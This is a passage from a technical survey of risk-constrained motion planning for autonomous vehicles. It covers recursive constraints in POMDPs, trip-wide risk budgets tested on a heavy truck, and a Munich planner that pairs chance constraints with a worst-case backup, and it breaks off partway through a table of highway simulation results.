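This adjustment makes the later decisions agree with the plan, but it allows the most risk in the least likely branches. Chong and colleagues illustrate this with a person who wants to limit the risk of going broke before retirement and might win a lottery. If the chance of winning is below 1 in 11, the optimal plan after a win is to squander the money, because a win is too rare to affect the average risk much.

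### The same conflict under a chance constraint

The rover's limit applies to an expected cost, but a probability of collision is also an average over branches, so the problem carries over. The invented junction with the yielding and the aggressive driver shows how. Suppose the ego vehicle watches the other car for two steps and then either crosses or stays where it is, and the planner wants it to cross as often as possible. There are four possible sequences of observations:

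| Observations | Probability | Belief that the driver is yielding | Risk of crossing | Share of the risk judged from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake, brake | 32.5% | 0.985 | 0.51% | 0.17% |
| Brake, no brake | 12.5% | 0.64 | 5.3% | 0.67% |
| No brake, brake | 12.5% | 0.64 | 5.3% | 0.67% |
| No brake, no brake | 42.5% | 0.05 | 13.6% | 5.78% |

Crossing only after "brake, brake" carries a risk of 0.17%, and the limit is 1%. Crossing after one of the two mixed sequences as well raises the total to 0.83%, but adding both would raise it to 1.50%. Under the best plan without random choices, the vehicle therefore crosses after "brake, brake" and after one mixed sequence, say "brake, no brake". It stays put after "no brake, brake", although the belief and the risk are the same after either mixed sequence.

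This plan meets the 1% limit when judged from the start. But if the other car brakes once and then stops braking, crossing carries a 5.3% risk, and a planner that applies the 1% limit afresh will not let the vehicle cross. The vehicle therefore crosses in 32.5% of approaches instead of the 45% on which the original plan was based. If the planner rejected a detour because a 45% chance of crossing was good enough, that choice may have been wrong.

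Under the adjusted limit of Chong and colleagues, the vehicle would cross. The limit in the "brake, no brake" branch would be (1% − 0.17%) / 0.125, or about 6.7%. In a branch with a probability below 1%, even a certain collision could satisfy the original constraint if the other branches added little risk.

### A limit at every reachable belief

Ho and colleagues propose the recursively constrained POMDP, in which the limit applies at every belief the plan can reach as well as at the start. At each of these beliefs, the expected cost of the actions taken so far plus the expected cost of the rest of the plan must stay within the original limit $\hat c$. The planner can keep track of this with a remaining allowance $d_t$:

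$$d_0 = \hat c, \qquad d_{t+1} = \frac{d_t - C(b_t, a_t)}{\gamma}, \qquad V_C(b_t) \le d_t$$

Here $C(b_t, a_t)$ is the expected cost of the action at the current belief, $V_C(b_t)$ is the expected cost of the plan from that belief onward, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Without discounting, $\gamma$ is 1 and each action reduces the allowance by its expected cost. The allowance does not depend on what the rover would have done in other branches.

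When the rover receives the report of rocks, it has not yet incurred any cost, so its allowance is still 5. Tunnel A would cost 8, which rules out always taking A. Heading for A and turning away if rocks are reported is acceptable but earns less than 10, so the rover chooses B at the outset and never has to revise this decision. The limit still applies to expected cost, so a rover with a small chance of meeting rocks may drive on and damage its wheels.

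Plans under an ordinary expected-cost limit sometimes need random choices to earn the most reward. Ho and colleagues prove that recursively constrained plans never do, as long as an acceptable plan exists and the limits continue indefinitely. Suppose an acceptable plan chooses at random between two actions at some point:

1. The actions lead to different records of actions and observations, and the limit applies to each record separately. A violation after one action cannot cancel out against a low cost after the other.
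2. If one action were already over the allowance at the point of choice, it would also be over the remaining allowance after at least one of the next observations. Both actions must therefore be acceptable.
3. The planner can keep the action with the higher expected reward, which is never worse than the mixture, and repeat this wherever the plan chooses at random.

In Li's planner, replacing a mixture with a single action preserved safety but could reduce the reward. Here, it reduces neither safety nor reward. The same reasoning rules out the randomised crossing at the junction, which met the 1% limit only on average.

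Bellman's principle holds again if the planner treats the belief and the remaining allowance together as the state. More generally, Carpentier and colleagues show that many planning problems are time consistent once the planner chooses an adequate state variable. *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (2015) also resolves Haviv's example, using a quantity it calls the "risk-to-go".

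### What the stricter limit costs

Ho and colleagues compared their search algorithm, ARCS, with CGCP, an established method for POMDPs with expected-cost limits. They tested CGCP both when run once at the start and when rerun at every step. Besides the two tunnels, the test problems included a choice between two doors, one of which hides a tiger, and RockSample, in which a rover decides which rocks to examine. A larger cave had three tunnels with rewards of 2, 1.5 and 0.5 and rock probabilities of 80%, 40% and 0%, respectively.

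The table gives the average reward, followed by the share of runs in which the remaining allowance fell below zero:

| Problem | CGCP, planned once | CGCP, replanned | ARCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two tunnels | 12.00 (51%) | 6.12 (0%) | 10.00 (0%) |
| Tiger | −1.69 (75%) | −2.98 (14%) | −5.75 (0%) |
| RockSample (4,4) | 10.43 (51%) | 1.68 (78%) | 6.52 (0%) |
| RockSample (5,7) | 11.98 (41%) | 9.64 (18%) | 11.77 (0%) |
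| RockSample (7,8) | 10.78 (36%) | 11.17 (20%) | 6.61 (0%) |
| Three tunnels | 1.61 (50%) | 1.22 (31%) | 1.03 (0%) |

ARCS never exceeded the allowance. Staying within it lowered the reward by about 2% in the medium-sized RockSample problem and by 36% in the three-tunnel cave, compared with CGCP when it planned once. In the cave, ARCS used an average of only 0.44 of its allowance of 1.

Replanning did not reliably solve the problem, even though this version of CGCP updated the remaining allowance at every step. In the smallest RockSample problem, the violation rate rose from 51% to 78%, while the reward fell by more than 80%. Choosing the next action at random can cause this, because the mixture can stay within the allowance while the action the rover takes exceeds it. The replanning results are less precise than the others because they come from 100 runs per problem instead of 1,000.

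ARCS loses some reward because its search is slow, rather than because its limit is stricter. With the limit set too high to have any effect, ARCS found a plan with a value of 14.9 in RockSample (5,7) after 300 seconds, whereas SARSOP, a standard solver for unconstrained POMDPs, found one with a value of 23.9. In a version with 247,809 states, after 300 seconds ARCS had found only a plan to drive straight to the exit. If the algorithm finishes, its plan is acceptable and close to optimal, but Ho and colleagues note that it may never finish. These times are far too long for a car that must make several decisions a second.

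Faster online planners often subtract a weighted safety penalty from the reward. In *Addressing Myopic Constrained POMDP Planning with Recursive Dual Ascent*, Stocco, Chundi and colleagues (2024) show that using the same weight throughout the search can lead to short-sighted choices. They make the weight depend on the history instead, and report safer outcomes in a small example and two large problems.

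Ho and colleagues test only expected costs, but suggest that probabilistic constraints would also benefit from recursion. RAO* already limits execution risk in a similar way, which rules out crossing after "brake, no brake" at the junction. If the vehicle keeps observing the other car while crossing, it has to wait for a third sighting of braking, as it does under Li's condition for recursive feasibility.

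Applying a risk limit everywhere is hard because the risk of an action depends on what the vehicle does later. *Recursive Constraints to Prevent Instability in Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Sedwards and Czarnecki, 2022) gives an example in which an agent chooses between left and right and may return to the same place. Its risk of failure must not exceed 85%, an illustrative figure. Going left now and right on any later visit carries an 82% risk, so left appears acceptable. But if the agent goes left on every visit, the risk is 89%. The agent therefore switches to right, which makes left appear acceptable again, and the learning process never settles. Lee and colleagues use recursive constraints to prevent this, though their faster approximate version is more cautious than the limit requires.

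### Checking each future belief

Zhitnikov and Indelman object that a constraint imposed at every belief with actions below it can still average over the beliefs at the end of the plan. In their example, a robot must be safe with probability 0.7 after its next step. Three equally likely observations would put its probability of being safe at 0.1, 1 and 1. The average is 0.7, so the plan passes, although the first observation would leave the robot with a 0.9 probability of being in danger.

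Their alternative uses two thresholds. A future belief passes if the probability of being safe, given that belief, is at least $\delta$. The whole sequence of future beliefs has to pass with probability at least $1 - \varepsilon$:

$$P\big(P(s_t \in C \mid b_t) \ge \delta \ \text{for every step } t\big) \ge 1 - \varepsilon$$

With $\varepsilon = 0$, every future belief must meet the threshold $\delta$, and the example fails this test. A planner can then reject an action as soon as it finds one belief below $\delta$. Unlike with RAO*'s pruning, it doesn't have to check the surviving actions again, but its guarantee covers only the futures it has sampled.

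Zhitnikov and Indelman tested this on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle, with 50 trials for each setting. When the robot planned one step ahead with $\delta$ at 0.9, it collided in 2 trials under the new constraint and 19 under an ordinary chance constraint. With $\delta$ at 0.7, it collided in 7 and 39. The advantage mostly disappeared when the robot planned two steps ahead. It then collided in 5 trials under the new constraint and 7 under a fast version of the ordinary one at 0.9, and in 12 and 13 at 0.7. With two steps, the ordinary constraint also applies at the intermediate beliefs, so it averages over less.

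They also criticise the ordinary constraint for becoming harder to meet as the horizon grows. For a car, a joint limit is meant to do this, because it bounds the total risk of a manoeuvre. A threshold for each belief, like a limit on each step, does not bound that total.

Zhitnikov and Indelman (2024), in *Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief Space Planning*, extend the method to a search that the robot can interrupt at any time. They point out that a planner with a constraint only at the start doesn't account for applying the constraint again when it replans, so its predictions differ from what the robot will do. Their search deletes an action once it leads to a belief below $\delta$ and removes that action's contribution from the estimated rewards higher up the tree. Otherwise, rewards from actions the robot will never take could influence its first move.

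Requiring every belief to pass can leave no acceptable action. If the model of movement uses a bell curve, which gives every position some probability, a long enough search will find an unsafe belief after every action. Zhitnikov and Indelman therefore assume that movement has a maximum range. This assumption is reasonable for the robot's own motors, but a limit on what other drivers might do is harder to justify.

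### When an average is the right target

A fleet operator might still prefer a limit that applies only at the start. In 1,000 approaches to the junction, the plan that includes crossing after "brake, no brake" would result in 450 crossings and about 8.3 collisions. Crossing only after "brake, brake" would result in 325 crossings and about 1.7 collisions. If the operator's target is at most 10 collisions per 1,000 approaches, both plans meet it, and the first plan moves more passengers.

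However, the 125 additional crossings cause about 6.7 of those collisions. An operator who wanted the best average would check whether taking the same risk elsewhere, perhaps at another junction, would save more time. A limit on each plan does not allow such comparisons between trips. It lets the planner use any leftover risk allowance in the same plan, even if doing so saves very little time for the added risk.

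The operator's calculation also assumes that the vehicle follows the branching plan as computed. A vehicle that replans under a fresh 1% limit will not make the additional crossings. If it follows the original plan, it starts this crossing even though it has calculated a 5.3% risk, and the people in both cars face that risk whatever the fleet's average is.

The strongest argument against a limit at every belief is that the vehicle may reach a dangerous situation through no choice of its own. In Haviv's example, no plan would be acceptable if every run had to keep the share of bad states below 12.5%, because chance alone puts half of the runs at 20%. Chong and colleagues conclude that constraints should cover only the consequences of decisions. For a car, these consequences are hard to separate from bad luck, since another driver's behaviour may depend on what the car did a moment earlier.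 Lee and colleagues instead have the agent take the lowest-risk action when every available action is over the limit, and ignore the reward until it is back within the limit.

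## An autonomous truck with a risk budget

Li's planner gives each new plan a 1% risk allowance, and a vehicle that replans once a second makes 3,600 plans an hour. In *Planning on a (Risk) Budget*, Huang and colleagues show how large the total of these allowances can become, and propose a planner that draws on a single risk budget for the whole trip. (This group, from UCLA and the company ISEE AI, is not the Huang group that developed the MIT planner.) They tested the planner in simulation and on a heavy truck.

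### How the allowances add up

Suppose a trip lasts 600 steps, its total risk must not exceed 1%, and each plan covers ten steps. The natural choice is to give each plan its proportional share, 1% × 10/600, or 0.017%. But a joint chance constraint lets the planner divide the risk unevenly within a plan, so it can put the whole 0.017% on the first step and none on the other nine. The vehicle carries out only the first step, and the next plan brings another 0.017%. Over 600 steps the allowances add up to 10%, ten times the target. (If the vehicle uses all of them, the probability of a collision is 9.5%, because it can crash only once.)

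In general, the excess can reach a factor of $N$, the number of steps in the horizon, so planning further ahead increases the worst-case excess.

Huang and colleagues show this with a racetrack that has two sharp curves. Driving at 70 mph is safe in both. The car has a 10% chance of crashing if it takes the first curve at 100 mph, and the same chance if it takes the second at 90 mph. The planner looks two curves ahead and must keep the risk of a crash over the whole track to at most 10%. Its first plan is 100 mph, then 70 mph, which uses the full allowance in the first curve. If the car gets through, the planner starts again with a new 10% allowance and chooses 90 mph for the second curve. The total risk is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 19%.

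The full excess requires a risk worth taking at every step, which is rare on a real road. Risk can also build up over repeated crossings that each stay within the limit. At the invented junction with the yielding and the aggressive driver, crossing after two sightings of braking has a 0.51% risk of collision, within a 1% limit on each plan. After a hundred such junctions, the probability of at least one collision is 40%.

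One remedy is to divide the trip's risk allowance equally among the steps, as Lindemann and colleagues do. *Recursive Feasibility of Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Mission-Wide Probabilistic Constraints* (Wang and Gros, 2021) shows why this becomes very conservative on long trips. To be 99% safe over 600 steps, the vehicle must be 99.9983% safe at each one. It could then never cross the junction, because even a yielding driver poses a 0.1% risk per step. Yet the 1% allowed for the whole trip would cover three crossings.

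### A budget that runs down

Huang and colleagues replace the limit on each plan with an interval risk bound:

$$P(\text{collision between steps } 0 \text{ and } T) \le \rho_0 + \delta T$$

The fixed part, $\rho_0$, suits a single task, such as parking a trailer. The growing part, $\delta T$, suits continuous operation, where a designer might want at most a given number of collisions per million steps. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* describes an earlier planner, p-Sulu, which lets users of unmanned aircraft and spacecraft set a risk bound for a whole task, along with a goal and a deadline.

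The planner enforces the bound by keeping a running balance, $\rho$:

1. Set $\rho$ to $\rho_0$.
2. Look for the cheapest sequence of $N$ actions whose computed risk fits within $\rho$.
3. If there is one, subtract from $\rho$ the risk of the first step and the risk of an emergency stop begun right after it. Carry out the first action.
4. If there is none, brake as hard as possible, or stay put if the vehicle is already stationary.
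5. Observe, update the belief, add $\delta$ to $\rho$ and return to step 2.

The condition in step 2 is

$$\sum_{i=k+1}^{k+N} \left[g(b_i) + g_{\text{stop}}(b_i)\right] \le \rho_k$$

where $g(b)$ is the probability of a collision under belief $b$, and $g_{\text{stop}}(b)$ adds up the collision probabilities during an emergency stop that begins there. If the budget is 1%, the next step has a risk of 0.1% and a stop from there has a risk of 0.3%, the planner deducts 0.4% and keeps 0.6%.

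As written, the algorithm deducts risk for a possible stop from the vehicle's budget at every replan, and doesn't restore it if the vehicle doesn't have to stop. The total deducted for passing a hazard therefore depends on how often the planner runs. Three seconds near an oncoming truck lead to three deductions at one replan a second, and sixty at twenty a second. The bound still holds, but the vehicle may use up its budget on stops it never makes. *Probabilistic Collision Risk Estimation through Gauss-Legendre Cubature and Non-Homogeneous Poisson Processes* (2025) makes a related criticism of planners that add up the risks of individual steps, and models the risk in continuous time instead.

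Only the first step and the emergency stop need a cautious forecast, one that assumes no further observations. For later steps, the planner can assume that it will observe whatever is most likely, which keeps the predicted uncertainty small. If this assumption turns out to be wrong, the vehicle may have planned the use of its risk budget badly, but it has still deducted the correct amount of risk for the step it took.

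A budget makes the vehicle's behaviour depend on what it did earlier in the trip. Suppose it has a risk budget of 1% for a trip with three of the invented junctions. To keep things simple, it deducts the full risk of each crossing at once and nothing for emergency stops. It crosses the first junction after two sightings of braking, which uses 0.51%. The remaining 0.49% is too little to do the same again, so at the second junction it waits for a third sighting and uses 0.33%. At the third junction it has 0.16% left, but no number of sightings brings the risk below 0.30%, so it never crosses unless the budget is topped up. If the top-up is 0.001% a second, it waits for more than two minutes.

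The same team's patent application, *Safe Non-conservative Planning For Autonomous Vehicles* (Baker, Cap and colleagues, 2022), proposes carrying unused risk budget over to the next task and alerting a human operator when little remains. It also treats getting stuck too often as a sign of poor predictions.

### Why the total stays within the bound

The proof is by induction. The claim is that whenever the planner finds an acceptable plan at step $k$, the probability of a collision from then until step $T$ is at most $\rho_k + \delta(T-k)$. Write $g$ and $g_{\text{stop}}$ for the two amounts that the planner deducts at step $k$. A collision can happen in three ways:

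- In the next step, with probability $g$.
- Later, after the planner has found another acceptable plan at step $k+1$. If the claim holds for later steps, this risk is at most the reduced budget plus all future top-ups, $\rho_k - g - g_{\text{stop}} + \delta(T-k)$.
- Later, after the planner has found no acceptable plan at step $k+1$. The vehicle then makes an emergency stop, which adds at most $g_{\text{stop}}$, and waits without risk until a plan fits the budget again. The top-ups it receives while waiting are part of $\delta(T-k)$, so the risk after it sets off again has the same bound as in the second case.

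The second and third cases exclude each other, so their shared bound counts only once:

$$g + g_{\text{stop}} + \left(\rho_k - g - g_{\text{stop}}\right) + \delta(T-k) = \rho_k + \delta(T-k)$$

Starting from step 0, this is the interval risk bound.

Li needed a special set of beliefs and actions for recursive feasibility. Here the vehicle can always stop, and it has already reserved part of its risk budget for stopping. The reserved amount is an average over what the vehicle may observe next, so the actual stop can be much riskier than this average, but the overall bound still holds.

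The proof assumes that the vehicle starts with an acceptable plan and that full braking always stops it within a fixed time. It also assumes that the probability models are correct. Huang and colleagues leave validating the models to others, while Baker and colleagues acknowledge that a vehicle with a poor model of other road users may exceed its bound. Finally, the proof assumes that nothing that happens to a stationary vehicle counts as a collision.

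### Two simulations

In the first simulation, the ego vehicle meets another vehicle turning left at a T-junction in a trailer yard. Both are about the size of a bus. The other vehicle always makes the same manoeuvre, but its path and timing vary according to the model the planner uses for its predictions. The risk limit is 1% with no top-up. The cost is 1 per second plus a penalty for hard acceleration and braking.

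Huang and colleagues ran 1,000 trials for each of four planners. One never revises its initial plan. Two others replan every second with a fresh 1% limit, one using the cautious forecast and the other the optimistic one.

| Planner | Collision rate | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Single plan | 0.7% | 24.68 |
| Fresh limit, cautious forecast | 0.1% | 24.18 |
| Fresh limit, optimistic forecast | 1.5% | 23.87 |
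| Risk budget | 1.0% | 24.02 |

The risk-budget planner collided in 10 of 1,000 trials, exactly its 1% limit, which Huang and colleagues take as a sign that it uses all the risk it is allowed. But that result is consistent with a true rate anywhere between about 0.5% and 1.8%. The evidence that the optimistic planner breaks the limit is also inconclusive, since a planner with a true rate of exactly 1% would have 15 or more collisions about 8% of the time.

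Compared with the cautious planner that replans, the risk-budget planner had ten collisions instead of one and reduced the cost by 0.6%. No operator would want that trade, but the planner makes it because its objective doesn't reward staying below the risk limit. Lowering the limit would reduce the harm without changing that incentive.

As Huang and colleagues point out, this simulation contains only one risky encounter, so a planner with a fresh limit has little opportunity to use its allowance repeatedly. The simulation therefore does not reproduce the racetrack problem, and the case against fresh limits depends on the proof, not the measured collision rates.

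The second simulation has three tractor-trailers. The ego vehicle turns left behind one of them while another approaches. The approaching truck has a 70% chance of turning and otherwise goes straight. The risk limit is one in a million, again with no top-up. None of the planners had a collision in 1,000 trials, and the risk-budget planner's cost was 9.6% lower than that of the cautious planner with a fresh limit. As in the MIT tests, there were too few trials to confirm that the limit was met, which would take about three million.

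Baker and colleagues report a version of this test with a limit of one in 100,000. The average costs were 27.18 for the single plan, 20.83 for the cautious planner with a fresh limit, 19.20 for the optimistic planner and 19.16 for the risk-budget planner. Most of the reduction seems to come from the optimistic forecast, since the optimistic and risk-budget planners both use it and their costs are nearly equal. The budget adds the guarantee that the optimistic planner lacks.

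### A real truck among virtual trailers

Huang and colleagues also ran the planner on a class 8 truck, the heaviest class in the United States. The truck had to turn right into an aisle while an oncoming tractor-trailer either went straight or turned left. The planner started with a risk budget of 0.001%, gained 0.0001% at each step, and replanned 20 times a second. It stayed within its budget and used most of it at the turn when the tractor-trailer also turned.

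The parked trailers and the other truck existed only in software, and a safety driver was on board. (Baker and colleagues give the top speed as 1.15 m/s², which is the unit of an acceleration. If they mean metres per second, the truck moved at walking pace.)

The demonstration shows that the planner is fast enough for a real vehicle and can handle one that follows commands poorly. The truck was too heavy to track the planned speeds well, so the team included the tracking error in the risk calculation. The demonstration does not test whether the truck can detect real vehicles or predict real drivers. Staying within the budget is also weak evidence of safety, because the budget counts only computed risks and the algorithm never lets the truck exceed it. Huang and colleagues plot three runs for each of the other truck's manoeuvres, far too few to measure a collision rate.

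### When a stopped vehicle is not safe

Passive safety is the idea that a stationary vehicle is safe. This is a reasonable simplification in a trailer yard, where traffic is slow, but on a public road an emergency stop can cause an accident. Bernhard (2022), in *Risk-Constrained Interactive Planning for Balancing Safety and Efficiency of Autonomous Vehicles*, warns that abrupt braking may provoke rear-end crashes, and cites studies in which human drivers hit autonomous vehicles from behind disproportionately often, mostly in minor accidents. In one of Bernhard's examples, an autonomous vehicle brakes suddenly during a left turn because the car ahead has slowed, and an oncoming driver who did not expect this hits it. Plus (2026), a developer of autonomous trucks, describes a truck that stopped unexpectedly with a human driver close behind, and classifies the stop as a hazard.

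The risk budget does not count such a crash if the truck is already stationary. The planner could count it, but then the proof would no longer work, because the truck needs somewhere to wait without risk until its budget recovers. If standing in a traffic lane had a risk of 0.01% per second and the top-up were 0.0001% per second, waiting would add risk a hundred times as fast as the bound allows. The truck would need a different final state, such as being stopped on a hard shoulder, and enough budget to get there. Planners with worst-case backups also need a safe final state.

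### From limits to rates per hour

Collision statistics are rates per hour or per mile, so a risk limit on each plan must be converted to compare with them. If a planner replans at every step and always uses its full allowance, the risk per step is between $\varepsilon/N$, when it spreads the risk evenly, and $\varepsilon$, when it puts all the risk on the first step. For Li's planner, with a 1% limit and three one-second steps, that is between 0.33% and 1% per second. Even at 0.33%, the vehicle would almost certainly violate its constraint within an hour.

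| Risk per second | Chance of at least one collision in an hour | Average time to a collision |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | over 99.99% | 100 seconds |
| 0.1% | 97% | 17 minutes |
| 0.0001% | 0.36% | 12 days |
| 0.000004% | 0.014% | 289 days |
| 0.0000008% | 0.003% | 3.8 years |

The 289 days are how long a million tasks of 25 seconds each take with non-stop driving. Huang and colleagues equate their limit of one in a million per task with about one collision per year of operation, on par with human drivers in trailer yards. The last row is an illustrative target for the road, one collision per million miles at an average of 30 mph. To meet it, a vehicle would need a $\delta$ of about eight billionths per second.

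A planner with a 1% limit on each plan is not necessarily a million times too dangerous, because most of a drive involves hardly any risk. But we can't derive a collision rate from that limit without knowing how often the vehicle comes close to it. We can convert the truck's top-up into a rate. If the truck adds 0.0001% once a second, the bound grows by 0.36% an hour, 25 times the human rate in trailer yards. If it adds that amount at each of its 20 replans a second, the bound grows by 7.2% an hour.

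A low average risk rate still allows a single dangerous manoeuvre, because unused budget accumulates. At the human trailer-yard rate, a truck that takes no risk for 100 hours accumulates a budget of 1.4%, and the interval risk bound allows it to use all of this at one junction. Capping the accumulated budget or adding a risk limit for each plan would prevent this.

The planner also has to compute such small probabilities correctly. A conformal margin for a limit of one in a million would require at least 999,999 calibration errors. Bernhard instead limits the share of time in which the vehicle violates a safety envelope, such as the minimum distance to the car ahead. The idea comes from human drivers, who regularly violate such envelopes in dense traffic. These violations are frequent enough for engineers to measure in a reasonable number of hours, but engineers still have to establish how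 many of them lead to a collision. Bernhard intends the method for speeds below 50 km/h, where accidents are less severe.

### Limits over a whole mission

Wang and Gros limit risk over a whole mission without a budget or an emergency stop. From the current state to the end of the mission, each new plan must be nearly as safe as the previous one. If the first plan is 99.5% safe and the mission requires 99%, replanning can lower the probability of staying safe by at most 0.5 percentage points in total. Over 100 replans, each new plan must then keep at least 99.995% of the old plan's probability of staying safe. An acceptable plan always exists, since the vehicle can continue with the old one.

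Unlike a risk budget, this rule lowers the required chance of success after bad luck. If another driver's behaviour reduces the old plan's chance of success to 95%, the new plan has to match roughly 95%, not 99%. Lucky missions offset unlucky ones, so the limit holds on average over all missions. The method requires every plan to extend to the end of the mission. Wang and Gros leave shorter horizons to future work and demonstrate the method only for systems with linear dynamics.

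*Solving Mission-Wide Chance-Constrained Optimal Control Using Dynamic Programming* (2022) states that no known form of stochastic model predictive control has a rigorous mission-wide guarantee, although Huang and colleagues had already published a proof that depends on passive safety. Cordiano, He and De Schutter (2026), in *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints*, still call the violation probability under constant replanning difficult to assess. They study limits with no end date, and their method counts only the first violation in each run, so the probabilities of a first violation at step 1, step 2 and so on add up to the total risk. This sum can stay below 1% forever only if its terms shrink towards zero quickly enough, for example because disturbances die out. Other drivers do not become more predictable during a trip, so a vehicle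 that drives indefinitely needs a bound that grows with time.

*Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (Schmid, Miller and colleagues, 2026) shows that limiting the probability of failure over a whole trajectory can also encourage deliberate failure. In its simplest example, a system can either fail for certain at zero cost or incur a cost of 1 for a 50% chance of staying safe. If the required probability of safety is only 25%, the lowest-cost policy is to fail on purpose half of the time. The remedy is to minimise only the cost of safe trajectories. In a simulated delivery task with a 60% safety target, this reduced the average cost of successful deliveries from 21.8 to 19.7. Minimising a vehicle's travel time creates the same incentive if the trip time is counted only up to a crash.

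Many recent planners still limit risk over a single time step or planning horizon. *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty* (2026) sets the same risk limit for every time step. *Collective Tube Model Predictive Control With Distribution-Free Joint Safety Certificates* (2026) proves joint safety over one horizon if the vehicle carries out the entire plan.

The term "risk budget" often refers to a limit that is not used up as the vehicle drives. In *CoSel* (2026), it is a threshold on the predicted collision probability that applies anew at every decision and corresponds to an observed risk of about 20%. That figure assumes that the vehicle keeps to the chosen manoeuvre. The vehicle can choose a different one at the next step, so it does not crash in a fifth of its decisions, but its safety depends on replanning in time.

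*Risk-Budgeted Control Framework for Balanced Performance and Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (Chang, Renganathan and Ahmed, 2025) describes a monitor that counts steps with too little safety margin instead of adding up probabilities. The monitor allows a fixed number of these steps within a sliding window and switches to a more cautious controller when the margin deteriorates. In the hardest simulated setting, where the detected position of a pedestrian was uncertain by 5 metres, 94% to 96% of 300 trials ended without a collision. Old steps stop counting towards the limit as the window moves on, so the limit does not cap the risk of a whole trip.

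How a planner divides a fixed risk budget also matters. *Bridging Conformal Prediction and Scenario Optimization* (2026) spreads the same total risk over the horizon in three ways and gets materially different control actions. *Risk-Bounded Multi-Agent Visual Navigation via Iterative Risk Allocation* (2025) shares one budget among several robots and transfers unused risk to those that would otherwise have no acceptable route. A fleet operator could use a similar scheme to shift risk to the trips where taking it saves the most time.

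## The Munich planner: a probabilistic plan with a worst-case backup

The truck's planner reserves part of its risk budget for an emergency stop. A planner from the Technical University of Munich is stricter and carries out an action only if the vehicle could still reach safety afterwards, whatever other drivers do within the traffic rules. Brüdigam, Olbrich and colleagues developed it with support from BMW and describe it in *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with a Safety Guarantee for Automated Driving* (2020). They consider chance constraints alone unacceptable for automated vehicles because they permit some violations. But preparing for the worst at every step makes a vehicle too cautious, so they combine chance constraints with worst-case planning.

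### Two problems at every step

The planner solves two optimisation problems in turn. The first produces an efficient trajectory under a chance constraint. It assumes that every other car continues its current manoeuvre, with Gaussian deviations, and keeps the ego vehicle out of a safety area around each predicted position.

The second problem starts from the state that the ego vehicle would reach after the first action of the efficient trajectory. From there, the planner looks for a fail-safe trajectory that avoids every position the other cars could reach. If it finds one, the vehicle carries out the efficient action and stores the fail-safe trajectory, followed by full braking to a standstill, as its new backup. There are four cases:

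| Efficient trajectory | Fail-safe trajectory | What the vehicle does |
|---|---|---|
| Found | Found | Takes the first efficient action |
| Not found | Found, starting from the present state | Takes the first fail-safe action |
| Found | Not found | Follows the stored backup |
| Not found | Not found | Follows the stored backup |

Only the first efficient action needs a backup, because the vehicle plans again before taking the second. The vehicle can therefore start a lane change without knowing that it can finish, as long as it can still return to its lane.

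This works for manoeuvres that the vehicle can abandon. At the invented junction, however, the vehicle would have no safe place to stop one step into the crossing, so it would never set off, as with a purely worst-case planner.

### Where another car could be

A reachable set contains every position that another car could occupy at a given moment if its driver keeps to the assumed limits. In the Munich study, other cars can accelerate at up to 5 m/s² and brake at up to 9 m/s². A car at position $x$ with speed $v$ is therefore, after $t$ seconds, somewhere between

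$$x + vt - 4.5\,t^2 \quad \text{and} \quad x + vt + 2.5\,t^2$$

as long as it has not come to a stop. This stretch is 7 metres long after one second and 28 metres after two. The planner enlarges it by the maximum sensor error and the size of both vehicles. It also joins the sets of neighbouring time steps to cover the moments in between.

Traffic rules keep the sets from filling the whole road. The planner assumes that other drivers

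- stay on the road and do not reverse,
- do not hit the car directly in front of them, and
- change lanes at most once within the planning horizon, and never at very low speed or into a small gap.

The fail-safe trajectory must end in a safe state, with the ego vehicle parallel to its lane, at least 22.5 metres behind any car ahead, and slow enough to avoid hitting that car if both then brake as hard as they can. This assumes that the ego vehicle's brakes are at least as strong as the other car's. Because the trajectory doesn't have to end at a standstill, the planner can use a two-second horizon, even though stopping from 27 m/s takes three seconds.

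### Why the vehicle always has a backup

The proof of recursive feasibility is by induction. The vehicle has to start with a valid backup. At each later step, one of two things happens:

- The planner finds a new fail-safe trajectory, which becomes the backup for the next step.
- The planner finds none, and the vehicle takes the next action of the old backup. The rest of that backup is still valid, because it was safe against every allowed behaviour and the other drivers have just shown one of them.

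Either way, the vehicle has a valid backup at the next step. The backup can't run out, because it ends with the vehicle standing still.

Li's proof required a set of beliefs and actions that is very hard to compute, whereas this planner needs to store only one trajectory. The guarantee also doesn't depend on the risk limit in the first problem. *Safe Stochastic Model Predictive Control* (Brüdigam, Jacumet and colleagues, 2022) extends the method to any stochastic controller for a system with linear dynamics and bounded disturbances. Its controller checks whether the next state will lie in a set from which the backup controller can always continue. It solves the backup problem only if this check fails or the stochastic controller finds no plan.

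*Safety and Efficiency in Model Predictive Control for Systems with Uncertainty* (Brüdigam, 2022) tested this version on a simple two-variable system, not a vehicle. Over 100 runs, the stochastic controller alone had an average cost of 880 and violated its constraint 0.89 times per run. A robust controller had no violations but a cost of 3,560. The combination also had no violations, at a cost of 1,130.

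### Highway simulations

In the driving study, the ego vehicle starts in the right-hand lane of a three-lane highway at 27 m/s (97 km/h), with five other cars around it. Both trajectories cover ten steps of 0.2 seconds.

The chance constraint requires only a 0.8 probability of staying outside the safety area around another car, and it applies to each step separately. If the steps were independent, a plan could have an 89% chance of entering a safety area at least once. The risk of a collision is lower, because the safety area is larger than the car itself and the backup plan is meant to prevent collisions.

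The actual margin may have been smaller still. The planner enlarges the safety area with an ellipse that should contain the other car's position with the required probability $\beta$. The paper gives $-2\ln\beta$ as a shortcut for the squared size of the ellipse in standard deviations, but the correct value is $-2\ln(1-\beta)$. At $\beta = 0.8$, the printed formula gives an ellipse that contains the position only 20% of the time, and raising $\beta$ shrinks the ellipse further. If the software used the printed formula, the efficient plans were riskier than intended, though the worst-case guarantee would still hold.

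Brüdigam and colleagues compared the combined planner with each of its two parts alone. In the regular scenario, all the other cars keep their speed and lane. In the emergency scenario, a car in the left lane brakes to a stop, the car behind it moves into the centre lane to avoid it, and the car ahead of the ego vehicle slows down.

| Scenario | Planner | Result | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | Chance constraint only | Overtakes two slower cars | 11.32 |
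| Regular | Fail-safe only | Stays behind | 40,300 |
| Regular | Combined | Overtakes two slower cars | 11.32 |
| Emergency | Chance constraint only | Collides | – |
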